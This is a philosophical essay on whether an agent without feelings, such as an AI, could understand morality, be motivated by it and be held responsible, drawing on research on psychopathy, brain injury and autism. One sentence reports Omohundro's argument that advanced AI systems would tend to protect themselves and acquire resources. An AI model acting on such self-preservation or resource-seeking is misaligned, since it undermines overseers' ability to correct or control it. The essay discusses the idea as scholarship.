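On Rodogno's theory, though, the agent would have to learn when anger is warranted, which is harder than learning to predict it. For example, motorists sometimes get furious with a driver who keeps to the speed limit. An agent could learn to predict their anger, but to have the concept of wrongness it would also have to know that the anger is unwarranted. It could ask whether the driver has done anything wrong, but then it would be using the concept that Rodogno wants to explain.

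This is a problem for Rodogno as well. Humans also need a way to tell whether their anger is warranted, and they can't tell from being angry, since the furious motorists are angry too. They might consider whether the driver put anyone in danger or broke a promise to get someone to hospital quickly. But an agent that had never been angry could consider the same facts. Rodogno would have to explain how having felt anger helps someone judge when it is warranted.

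Semler's last reply is that nobody should assume in advance that an agent without moral emotions would misuse the concept. Rodogno can't easily object that using a concept isn't the same as having it, because Semler cites Rodogno's own chapter for her standard of what having a concept requires. He could still say that a zombie merely produces the right words, but then he would need an argument that emotion is what the zombie lacks.

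Rodogno also argues that people need emotions in order to acquire the concept of wrongness as they grow up. Mendieta and Wagner (2024), in *The Aristotelian Robot*, similarly claim that morality involves emotion before it engages reason. This is plausible for humans. A small child may be upset that she has made her brother cry long before she can say what she did wrong. Semler accepts this about humans but denies that every agent has to learn morality this way. Mendieta and Wagner themselves propose a way to develop moral robots.

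### Sliwa and other ways of knowing

Emotions may also help people recognise wrongdoing. Suppose a man at a dinner party tells a funny story about his wife's disastrous job interview. One of the guests feels uneasy and knows at once that he shouldn't have told it. She doesn't work out why until the next morning, when she realises that his wife had told him about the interview in confidence.

On Paulina Sliwa's account, the guest already had moral understanding at the table, because moral understanding is knowing right from wrong. Sliwa criticises accounts like the one Semler takes from Alison Hills for confusing this knowledge with the ability to put it into words. She also thinks emotional experiences like the guest's give people a fuller idea of what makes an act wrong.

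But as Semler points out, Sliwa allows that people can get moral understanding in several ways, so an agent without feelings could use those that don't depend on emotion. At the dinner, such an agent might notice that the wife has stopped eating, remember that the interview was private and conclude, perhaps before the guest does, that her husband has betrayed her trust.

Whether the other ways give an agent the same understanding depends on what there is to understand. Someone can learn that milk has gone sour by drinking it or by testing its acidity, but she can learn what sour milk tastes like only by drinking it. If the husband's story was wrong because it betrayed a confidence, an agent without feelings can know everything that made it wrong. If it was also wrong because humiliation feels awful, the agent can know that the wife badly wants the feeling to end, but not what is so bad about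 it.

This suggests perhaps the best argument for requiring feeling. Pain seems to be bad mainly because of how it feels, not because it makes people limp or complain. So an agent that knew only pain's causes and effects would know that pain is bad but not what is bad about it. It could pass all of Hills's tests of understanding by citing pain in its explanations, without understanding the pain it cited.

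Semler grants that an agent without feelings might not fully grasp what makes some acts wrong, but she denies that moral agency requires a full grasp. People's understanding of one another's feelings varies widely, and those who understand least are still moral agents. She gives the example of a man who doesn't know first-hand what it is like to be a woman in the workplace. Saying that he therefore couldn't understand why her experience matters would excuse him too easily. Similarly, someone who has never been humiliated can be to blame for humiliating somebody else. But he has been hurt in other ways, so his case shows only that a moral agent can manage with a partial grasp of how harm feels, not with none.

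### Moral judgment without rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have a different reason for doubting that machines could be moral agents. They argue that nobody could program moral judgment into a machine. Their subject is autonomous weapons, but the argument applies to machines in general. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets it out in roughly this way:

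1. A machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could codify it, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody could codify moral judgment.
3. So no machine could exercise moral judgment.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat the first premise as fairly obvious, because computers follow instructions that programmers write. To support the second, they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy denies that moral judgment rests on general principles at all. Other philosophers accept moral principles but think that only someone who already has good judgment can apply them.

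Véliz also thinks that morality is hard to reduce to rules, and she gives an example of how a rule can go wrong. A programmer who doesn't want an algorithm to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. But vaccinating children is right even though it makes them cry. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the algorithm would still be avoiding tears instead of suffering, and it would go wrong again in the next case nobody had foreseen.

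The argument so far has not involved consciousness. Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser don't take a position on what moral judgment requires instead of rules. It might be phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and verdicts about particular cases until they fit together. They think a programmed computer couldn't have any of these, so they don't need to choose.

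Semler objects that the argument combines two separate problems. If a machine can't make moral judgments because it follows a list of rules, the problem is how people have programmed it, not that it isn't conscious. An agent could lack consciousness and still deliberate without a rulebook. Consciousness also wouldn't make up for a bad rulebook. For example, Véliz's algorithm would still be wrong about vaccines even if it felt distress whenever a child cried.

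The first premise is also doubtful. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine-learning system can infer its own principles from many examples, so no programmer has to state them. Engineers now build most AI systems this way. Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for recognising a friend's face, but a phone can learn to do it, and there is no reason to think that the phone feels anything. The phone still follows instructions, but these are for doing arithmetic and don't state principles about faces. Similarly, a person's brain cells obey the laws of physics, but this doesn't mean that anyone could codify her moral judgment.

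The example of the phone shows that a machine can have an ability its programmers couldn't codify. It doesn't show that a machine could learn moral judgment. Recognising a face is much easier than judging whether to break a promise, and a system that learns morality from people's verdicts may pick up their prejudices too. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that if they are right, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". To defend a claim that strong, they would have to show that no method of building a machine could give it moral judgment.

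Two of the three, Jenkins and Purves, later argued in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016) that people will have serious difficulty programming AI agents to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the agents are conscious. They also warned that if the agents had moral standing, creating them to do our bidding would raise new worries. In 2017, Jenkins, Purves and Brian Talbot argued that because robots lack consciousness, they can't make moral decisions or act for reasons. Semler complains that the three don't explain why lacking consciousness would have this effect.

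### Whether an agent that feels nothing could care

An agent could judge perfectly what is right and still not act on it. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as "where thought becomes practical". When someone concludes that she ought to help a stranger, we expect her to feel some inclination to do it. An agent that knew what was right but had no motivation to do it would hardly count as a moral agent.

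Véliz adopts David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate people to act morally without sentiments or passions. On her account, a zombie that knew it was standing on the woman's foot would have no moral motive to move. She quotes David Shoemaker's claim that for someone with no emotional investment in what she might do, "all options are on an equal footing".

Semler, like Véliz, thinks that action requires a desire. They disagree only about whether the desire has to involve feeling. Hume's support for Véliz is limited, because he thought that some passions, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. But he still thought that people feel these passions, however faintly, so he doesn't clearly support Semler either.

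Semler's first argument starts from the failure of psychological egoism, the theory that people always act for their own benefit. On one version, they always try to get as much pleasure as possible. Most philosophers reject egoism because people sometimes help others for the others' sake, regardless of how it makes them feel. Semler infers that moral motivation could exist without feelings.

This doesn't follow. A man who jumps into a canal to save a drowning child is trying to save the child, not to make himself feel better, but he may still jump because he feels a rush of fear for the child. Egoism is a view about what people are trying to achieve when they help others, so it could be false even if no one could be motivated to help without feeling something.

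Semler's better argument relies on a standing desire for other people to be well off. An agent without feelings that had this desire would move if it learned that its weight was hurting the woman's foot. Semler adds that such an agent might have more desires about others than about itself, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying selfish ones. But an agent can pursue things for itself without enjoying them, so whether it was selfish would depend on what it wanted and how much. Véliz discusses Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources because this would help them achieve their other goals.

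Véliz would deny that a standing desire amounts to caring. She thinks it is misleading to say that AI systems have "drives", because nothing pulls at them the way hunger or love pulls at people. They just do what someone designed them to do. A chess program, for example, ranks some moves above others but doesn't care whether it wins.

But a chess program lacks much more than feelings. Someone who cares about a friend notices when he goes quiet, and doesn't take his word when he says he is fine. She reconsiders what he needs if her advice makes things worse, and she gives up things she wanted for herself. A chess program does nothing like this for its king. An agent with functional concern for the friend could do all of it without feeling anything.

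Suppose a woman visits her sick brother every week because she wants him to recover, and does everything a devoted sister would do. He then learns that she has never felt glad when he improved or sad when he got worse. He might well be hurt and say that she didn't love him, but he could hardly deny that she had acted for his sake. So even if love requires feeling, a moral agent needs only to act for other people's sake, which may not require it. This doesn't fully answer Véliz, because the sister has presumably felt glad or sad about other things, and may know from her own illnesses why her brother wants to get better. An agent that had never felt anything would want him to recover without knowing what it is like to be ill, so the argument about motivation becomes the argument about understanding again.

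### What each side would have to show

Véliz and her allies could use "understand" and "care" only for states that involve feeling, but that would assume their conclusion. To argue for it, they would have to identify something that a moral agent needs and that no unfeeling state could provide. They can't appeal to the zombie's mistakes, since it makes only the mistakes a human would make. Their best candidate is knowing what is bad about pain. They would have to show that an agent without this knowledge can't move off someone's foot for the reason that it hurts her, even if the agent believes it is hurting her and wants the pain to stop.

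They would then have to explain why an agent with this gap couldn't be a moral agent at all, since the gap might affect only some of its actions. An agent that had never felt anything might be responsible for cheating at cards or breaking a promise, but not for cruelty. Such a moral agent would be odd, but Véliz's argument about pain doesn't rule it out. Rodogno's argument would rule it out if he could show that people need to have felt guilt or anger to judge when these emotions are warranted.

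To settle the question, Semler would have to show that an agent could learn from descriptions alone that pain is bad for the person who has it, not just that people try to avoid it. Her weaker conclusion, which leaves the burden of proof with her opponents, is much easier to defend. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser leave open whether moral judgment requires consciousness, and Sliwa allows that people can reach moral understanding without emotion. Véliz plausibly explains how humans understand harm, but she hasn't shown that there is no other way to understand it.

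## Evidence from psychopathy, autism and brain injury

As Semler admits, researchers have no emotionless agent to study. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute therefore turn to people whose emotions differ from the norm. Some feel little guilt or pity, some lost much of their emotional life to a tumour or a burst blood vessel in the brain, and some struggle to read other people's feelings. If people who feel almost no guilt can still tell right from wrong, moral judgment doesn't require a normal amount of guilt. But the judgment may depend on feelings, at least in humans, if people lose both together.

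A person can know that society condemns stealing, personally believe it is wrong, say in a laboratory that they would never do it, and still steal. A study that measures only one of these may reveal little about the others.

### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional distinction

In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Monique Wonderly describes psychopathy as a personality disorder marked by antisocial behaviour, shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. She adds that real psychopaths, unlike those in films, are not especially sadistic. Clinicians usually diagnose the disorder with a revised version of the Psychopathy Checklist. Many researchers instead give ordinary volunteers a questionnaire and compare high scorers with low scorers, so the participants called "psychopathic" in different studies may range from violent prisoners to rather cold students.

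In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones. In the test, as Neil Levy describes it in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), participants hear about various kinds of misbehaviour and say whether each would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting someone or pulling their hair is wrong whatever the teacher says.

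Blair's psychopaths, a small group, didn't reliably make this distinction. They tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed them, so they treated talking in class like hitting. A popular explanation is that they lack empathy. On this view, someone who doesn't feel for the victim won't see her suffering as a reason not to hit her, regardless of the rules, so hitting will seem to him like any other breach of the rules.

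But if all rules seemed alike to the psychopaths, they could just as easily have said that hitting is fine when the teacher allows it. Perhaps they were trying to make a good impression, since condemning everything is safe for someone whose character is in question. In Blair's version of the test, participants rated each act separately, so they could give the sternest answer every time.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, prevented this strategy by making participants choose which acts were morally wrong and which only broke conventions. They tested 109 prisoners with varying levels of psychopathy. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict his performance, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ, which has nothing to do with psychopathy. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say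 that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is weaker than concluding that they do know.

Even a perfect score would not show that a psychopath himself regards the acts as moral wrongs. He might only have learned which acts other people regard that way, just as someone who eats whatever he likes can learn which foods are kosher. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that tried to separate people's own moral standards from their knowledge of society's. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's.

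A post on the Brains Blog, *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, defends the more sweeping view that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and so don't make moral judgments in the ordinary sense. It describes an experiment on reactions that take less than a second, too fast for anyone to control or easily fake. Moral wrongs automatically triggered a negative response in people low in psychopathy. The response was much weaker or absent in people high in psychopathy, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality.

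The experiment is good evidence that something is missing, but it is disputed whether that thing is part of moral judgment. A woman who learned Italian at forty may know exactly how offensive a word is and feel no jolt when she hears it. She still judges correctly that she shouldn't say it to her mother-in-law. Véliz would answer that the woman has felt the jolt in her first language, and that this is how she knows what offence is.

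### Psychopathy and moral dilemmas

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They concentrated on sacrificial dilemmas and moral reasoning tasks, and left out the moral/conventional test. In sacrificial dilemmas, participants say, for example, whether they would push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five people. In moral reasoning tasks, they usually rank reasons, such as those for and against stealing a drug to save a dying wife.

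The average correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychopathy therefore accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. The true correlation may be lower, since it was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although that gap could be due to chance.

An atypical answer may also not be a mistake. Marshall and colleagues scored willingness to push the man as a sign of a moral deficit because most people refuse. But a utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever has the best consequences overall, would say that pushing him is right. The reasoning tasks are less open to this objection, and the correlation on those was 0.10, too small for the researchers to distinguish from zero. But on the best-known of these tasks, people with more psychopathic traits gave noticeably less weight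 to general principles such as human rights.

In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at a questionnaire that asks which considerations matter to people when they judge an action. More psychopathic people gave less weight to most of them, and the correlation was strongest for harm, at −0.26. This looks more like a difference in priorities than a failure to understand what harm is. The researchers suggest that the simplest explanation is that psychopaths understand morality but don't care about it. Maaike Cima and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2010, after finding that psychopathic offenders answered sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did.

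There are two reasons to be wary of the small average effects. First, psychopathy is a bundle of traits, so a total score could hide effects that cancel out. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, which used the Psychopathy Checklist, found that the four components of psychopathy had contrasting links with people's decisions in the dilemmas. Second, the dilemmas may be too easy to answer by reasoning alone. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* makes this criticism, and reports that psychopathic traits do affect people's judgments about frightening others. Everyone has heard that killing is wrong, but far fewer people have heard a rule about how long one may let a friend believe, as a joke, that her child is missing. Judging that requires appreciating what the friend is going through.

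The wording of the question also matters. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked, for each, whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save others and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. If this holds more widely, a lack of feeling changes what people are prepared to do more than what they think is right.

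### Brain injury in adulthood

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. People with damage to it often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but lose much of their capacity for compassion, shame and guilt. They seem to offer a more direct test of emotion's role in moral agency than psychopaths do, because researchers know roughly what changed and when.

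*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested six such patients. All had suffered the damage as adults, two from surgery to remove tumours and four from burst blood vessels. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the study's purpose rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as less badly affected. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve patients whose injuries had spared the brain areas thought important for emotion.

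All participants read 50 short scenarios and answered a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Some scenarios had no moral content. In others the harm was indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The ventromedial patients answered both kinds much as the other participants did. They also answered normally when the harm was direct but the right answer was obvious. For instance, all six refused to abandon a baby merely to escape the burden of caring for it.

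Ventromedial patients differed from healthy people on 13 scenarios in which a direct and horrible act would save several lives, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people. The odds that a patient would say yes to the act were 4.7 times those for a healthy person. If a healthy person had a one-in-three chance of agreeing to a particular sacrifice, a patient's chance would be about 70 percent.

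Koenigs and colleagues think that the patients relied on the explicit rules they still knew, such as doing the most good and not harming people. When only the rule against harm applies, the patients refuse to do harm, like anyone else. When the two rules conflict, most people are swayed partly by their horror at the act. The patients feel much less of this horror, so they are more inclined to choose the option that saves more lives. The researchers conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgments about this type of case.

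That conclusion is about "normal" judgment, and a judgment can be abnormal while still responding to moral reasons. The patients were responding to a genuine one, since five deaths are worse than one, and many philosophers would agree with their answers. They don't seem to have lost the ability to act for moral reasons. The researchers also asked only what people would do. Given what Tassy and colleagues found, the patients may have agreed with everyone else about which sacrifices were acceptable, and only been more willing to make them.

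Other research has found what looks more like a real mistake. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, reports that ventromedial patients tend to judge actions by their results and neglect the intentions behind them. If a man loosened the wheels on his rival's car, not knowing that it was about to be scrapped, most people would condemn him, but a patient who looked only at the outcome might see little wrong. The patients also blame people who cause harm by accident, which makes their judgments hard to defend as a moral theory. The review suggests that they have trouble taking account of anything removed from what they are currently perceiving, including other people's intentions. If so, the problem might lie in their imagination as much as in their feelings.

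McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory and for picturing scenes. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and skin sensors showed more emotional arousal as they decided. Together with the findings from ventromedial patients, these results make it more likely that emotion influences people's judgments in these dilemmas, but they don't show which group's judgments are right.

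### Brain injury in early childhood

Children often recover better from brain injuries than adults do, but damage to the prefrontal cortex appears to be an exception. In the 1990s, neurologists examined two young adults who had suffered such damage as infants. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months old. The other was a 23-year-old man who had had a brain tumour removed at three months old. Both had grown up in stable homes with attentive parents, and their siblings had turned out well.

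Both scored normally on tests of basic intellectual ability. But the woman stole from her family, lied constantly and showed a dangerous disregard for her baby's needs. The man ran up large debts, stole, and threatened people. Neither expressed guilt. When the neurologists gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do. The same team had studied more than 25 people who had injured this part of the brain as adults. Those patients often managed their lives badly, but they generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and they could still explain what people ought to do.

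*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) later reported a similar contrast. Patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged while they were growing up were more inclined to accept breaking moral rules for selfish reasons, while patients injured as adults rejected this as firmly as healthy people did. In the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, the researchers liken the early-injury patients to people with psychopathy, but add that the typical psychopath doesn't have the same brain damage.

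The obvious interpretation is that humans need moral feelings to learn morality, but can keep much of what they have learned if the feelings fade. This supports Rodogno's claim that people acquire the concept of wrongness through emotion. It also weakens the argument Semler could make from the adult patients, who judge most cases well but may still be relying on what they learned through decades of feeling guilt and pity before their injuries.

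However, an injury in infancy affects more than feelings. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* raises the possibility that distant parts of the brain need signals from this region to develop properly. A small early injury could then disrupt a large network, including parts that have little to do with emotion. The neurologists who examined the two young adults suspected that the damage had disrupted their ability to learn from reward and punishment. They thought the right treatment might allow other brain systems to take over that learning. If a human child might learn morality by another route, it would be rash to assume that Semler's robot couldn't.

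### Autism and the two kinds of empathy

Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that moral agency doesn't require empathy. As Semler summarises her 2002 argument, autistic people lack empathy but still deliberate about morality and make moral judgments. The blog post *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) quotes Kennett's remark that some of them compensate for the deficit and become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents". She infers that a lack of empathy alone can't explain what is wrong with psychopaths.

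Elisa Aaltola reaches the opposite conclusion because she describes autism differently. She says that autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy, or working out what others feel, but have plenty of affective empathy, and that psychopaths show the reverse pattern. Since autistic people are moral agents and she thinks psychopaths are not, she infers that moral agency depends on affective empathy.

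Suppose an autistic man doesn't notice that a colleague has been crying. When someone tells him that her father has died, he is upset for her and offers to work her shifts. Kennett could point to his failure to notice, while Aaltola could point out that he was upset once he knew. If Aaltola describes him correctly, he isn't an example of morality without empathy. He shows at most that someone can be a good moral agent without being quick to read faces, as long as they can find out what people feel in other ways. Semler makes the same allowance for an agent that feels nothing.

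Research on alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own emotions, gives a further reason to doubt Kennett's premise. Many autistic people have alexithymia, but many do not, and plenty of people who aren't autistic have it. Some psychologists therefore suspect that researchers have attributed to autism difficulties with empathy that are actually associated with alexithymia. Alexithymia also makes empathy harder to measure by questionnaire. A woman with alexithymia may feel her chest tighten at a friend's bad news but be unable to say whether she is sad, frightened or unwell. If a questionnaire asked how often she feels sorry for people, her answer might make her seem colder than she is.

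Alexithymia does seem to affect moral judgment. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links alexithymic traits to a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several, and attributes this to weaker concern for the victim. The ventromedial patients differed in the same direction. But this finding is about alexithymia and should not be generalized to autistic people. If autistic people vary this much, then "autistic people lack empathy" and "autistic people have high affective empathy" are both too simple, and neither Kennett nor Aaltola can base an argument on autistic people as a single group.

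Aaltola's comparison of psychopaths and autistic people can show that affective empathy explains their different behavior only if the two groups are alike in other relevant ways. But the groups also differ in how they treat their own plans and promises, and this might explain why psychopaths behave so much worse.

The dispute matters for Semler because her nonconscious agent, which has only cognitive empathy, would fit Aaltola's description of psychopaths far better than Aaltola's description of autistic people. So even if Kennett were right about autism, her examples would be a poor guide to how such an agent would fare.

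### Semler's reading of psychopathy

Semler offers two ways to explain psychopaths without making affective empathy a condition of moral agency. The first is that they are bad moral agents, who understand what morality requires but either choose to ignore it or aren't motivated to follow it. Similarly, a landlord who knows that his tenant's boiler leaks, but doesn't fix it because repairs cost money, is a moral agent behaving badly, and few people would excuse him on learning that he felt no pity for the tenant. The small correlations that Marshall and colleagues found fit this explanation well, but the fast-reaction experiment and the findings about fear fit it less well.

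Semler's second reading, for which she cites Paul Litton's work, is that psychopaths may not be moral agents for a different reason, which is that they have a wide range of problems governing themselves rationally. Someone who can't stick to a plan or learn from his mistakes will be bad at responding to reasons of every kind, including selfish ones. The landlord looks after his own interests very well, but a man who borrows from his friends, gambles the money away and then loses his job for not turning up has a more general problem, and his lack of pity may be only a small part of it.

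A critic can object that poor self-government might itself come from a lack of feeling. The two young adults with early brain injuries played a card game in which some packs paid well at first but lost money over time. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid these packs, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky card. The two patients kept choosing the losing packs and never developed this reaction, although their skin responded normally to a sudden loud noise. Patients injured as adults behave the same way. Perhaps people need to feel a little dread to avoid repeating their mistakes, in which case Semler's second explanation would also depend on emotion.

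This objection has some force for humans, but less against Semler's claim about possible agents, because the twinge seems to matter for its function, which is to warn the player about a bad pack before he has worked out the odds. A computer could avoid the bad packs by keeping a running total for each one, presumably without feeling any dread.

### From less feeling to none

All the people in these studies were conscious and had some feelings. Koenigs and colleagues report that ventromedial patients can be irritable, and in one experiment they rejected unfair offers of money more often than other people did, apparently out of anger. People high in psychopathy react normally to many unpleasant things. Everyone studied therefore has the basic sense of pleasure and pain that Véliz requires, so she can accept that psychopaths know right from wrong without giving up her view.

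Marshall and colleagues' figures suggest that the link between feeling and moral judgment is weak, so that people who feel much less judge only slightly differently. Even if that is right, it would be risky to conclude the same about an agent with no feelings, because a complete absence of feeling could change moral judgment far more than a large reduction does.

The evidence that looks most favourable to Véliz's side is inconclusive too, because people in these studies who feel less concern for others usually also do less of what concern makes people do. The woman injured at 15 months felt no guilt when she stole, but she also didn't apologise, make amends or stop, so her case can't show whether she needed felt guilt or only functional guilt. To test whether the feelings themselves are needed, researchers would have to find someone who felt nothing for other people but still looked after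 them as reliably as anyone else. None of the patients or prisoners in these studies fits that description.

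## Whether an agent that feels no guilt can be held responsible

Suppose an artificial moral agent promises to carry its neighbour Ruth's boxes indoors before a storm. She has told it that one box contains her late mother's letters. The agent knows that rain is coming and that it ought to go, but it wants to finish a game of chess, and by the time it arrives the rain has made the ink run. Ruth is furious, but the agent feels no guilt, since it has never felt anything. Philosophers disagree about whether her anger makes sense because they disagree about what responsibility requires.

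### Reasons and reactive attitudes

On the traditional view, someone is responsible for an action if she had control over it and knew what she was doing. Semler, like many philosophers, understands control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and decide accordingly. The agent had this ability, because it knew that its promise counted in favour of going, and it would have gone if Ruth herself had been stuck out in the storm.

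Philip Pettit's theory gives a similar result. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, explains that Pettit ties responsibility to a kind of freedom. Pettit's free agent is described without reference to feeling, as one that acts on reasons it finds compelling and discusses them with others who don't coerce or manipulate it.

Some theories of this kind mention consciousness, but Neil Levy's requires only access consciousness, which Ruth's agent has. Levy thinks agents need access consciousness to check their intentions against their long-term values, according to *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy* in The Philosophers' Magazine. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, think that awareness of a harm can make someone more blameworthy for causing it, but that responsibility doesn't require consciousness.

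P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" started a different tradition, which focuses on the reactive attitudes, people's emotional responses to the good or ill will that others show. If someone ignores your call for help, you may resent it, a bystander may be indignant on your behalf, and the person who ignored you may later feel guilty. If that person had come, you would have been grateful. On this approach, people hold one another responsible by having and expressing these attitudes, which involve a demand for good will. Ruth's anger would fade if she learned that the agent had spent the afternoon trapped in a lift, because its absence would no longer show disregard for her.

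Michael McKenna, whom Shoemaker discusses at length, compares these exchanges to a conversation. Ruth's anger makes sense as a message only if the agent can understand it as a demand and reply to it, perhaps with guilt. McKenna thinks an agent must be able to resent others before anyone can appropriately resent it, since otherwise it can't understand what a person who resents it is demanding. Ruth's agent has never resented anyone, though it may know exactly why she is shouting.

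Semler accepts that her argument won't convince people who hold this kind of theory. She distinguishes being responsible from holding someone responsible. On her view, the agent is as responsible for the ruined letters as a human would be, but its lack of feeling limits how Ruth can hold it responsible. McKenna could not easily accept this, because he thinks an agent is responsible only if it can take part in the emotional exchange.

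### Deontic and responsible moral agents

An agent might also do wrong without deserving blame. In her thesis, Semler calls an agent that can act rightly or wrongly a *deontic* moral agent, after the philosophers' term for concepts such as right, wrong and permissible. A *responsible* moral agent, which is a moral agent in the full sense, can also deserve blame for the wrong it does.

One of Semler's examples of a merely deontic agent is Lennie, the farm worker with an intellectual disability in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie accidentally kills several animals and finally a woman. He knows, to some extent, that he has done wrong, but Semler doesn't think he is responsible. Children are another example. When a girl punches a classmate, adults think she has done something wrong, not just something that would be wrong if she were older.

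Semler supports the distinction with the case of Kanav, who steals a coworker's dog because somebody forces him to. The theft is wrong, but Kanav isn't to blame. Semler infers that some agents could do wrong without ever being to blame. A critic might reply that Kanav's theft counts as wrong only because he is generally a responsible person. Semler finds it implausible that doing wrong should require a more sophisticated capacity that the agent isn't using at the time. Another critic might say that children are a little responsible. Semler agrees that responsibility comes in degrees, but thinks that an agent either can do wrong or can't.

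Semler treats four capacities as central to moral agency. An agent needs only two of them, action and moral concepts, to do wrong. To be responsible, it also needs responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck responds to what makes helping Jim right. Semler agrees, but denies that Huck deserves praise, because he doesn't understand why it is right. Many readers admire Huck because his sympathy overrides his bad principles. They may think Semler has things backwards if she denies him credit and gives it to an agent that can explain itself but feels nothing.

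Ruth's agent understands what it did, so Semler would hold it responsible. A follower of Strawson could use her distinction to conclude instead that the agent did wrong but isn't to blame. This is more plausible than treating the agent like the rain, which did nothing wrong. But he couldn't excuse the agent for understanding too little, as he could Lennie, because the agent understands everything except, perhaps, how Ruth feels.

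### Corporate guilt

Corporations already provide a test of these theories, since many philosophers think a company can be to blame without feeling anything. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. Shoemaker, who lived in New Orleans at the time, recalls that everyone was angry with BP but nobody could work out where to direct the anger. Some people boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott mostly hurt small-business owners.

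People can blame a company's executives, but sometimes a company may do wrong when no individual is to blame. Christian List and Pettit have shown how a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose a company will open an oil well only if the cement is sound, the crew is competent and the alarms work. Each of its three directors doubts a different condition. If they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one and the company opens the well, even though every director would have voted against opening it. Pettit thinks groups have good reason to vote on the conditions separately, because it keeps their decisions consistent with their earlier judgments.

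Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that if a company can have beliefs and desires of its own, it can also have its own guilt, or at least the parts of guilt that moral agency requires. On their list, an agent that feels guilty:

- believes that it is to blame for something bad, because of its ill will or lack of regard for others;
- keeps its attention on its own blame;
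- regrets what it did, and may be sad or angry with itself;
- tends to express this regret, accept harsh treatment and compensate the victims;
- tends to change its ways, and to show that it is willing to;
- regards these responses as appropriate, and doesn't adopt them only for strategic reasons.

Their example of a corporate agent is Acme, an imaginary chemical manufacturer that aims to make a profit and protect the environment. Suppose Acme poisons a river. Its board might conclude that the company put profit before safety, return to the subject at every meeting, compensate the people downstream, accept a fine without appealing and rewrite its procedures. Rewriting the procedures is what distinguishes guilt from public relations. If Acme would drop all of this as soon as the newspapers lost interest, its regret would be insincere. Acme's guilt also doesn't have to match its directors'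 feelings, because they make decisions from the company's point of view and may not personally care about the river.

Björnsson and Hess doubt it matters that Acme would never feel the sting of guilt. In humans, the sting draws attention to the wrong and motivates people to put it right, but a company can do both by other means. Consciousness may also help a person bring information together, but Acme's managers can do that for the company by sending one another reports. Björnsson and Hess see nothing else that experience contributes to responsibility. They acknowledge that some readers will instead conclude that something must be wrong with defining moral agency by its functions.

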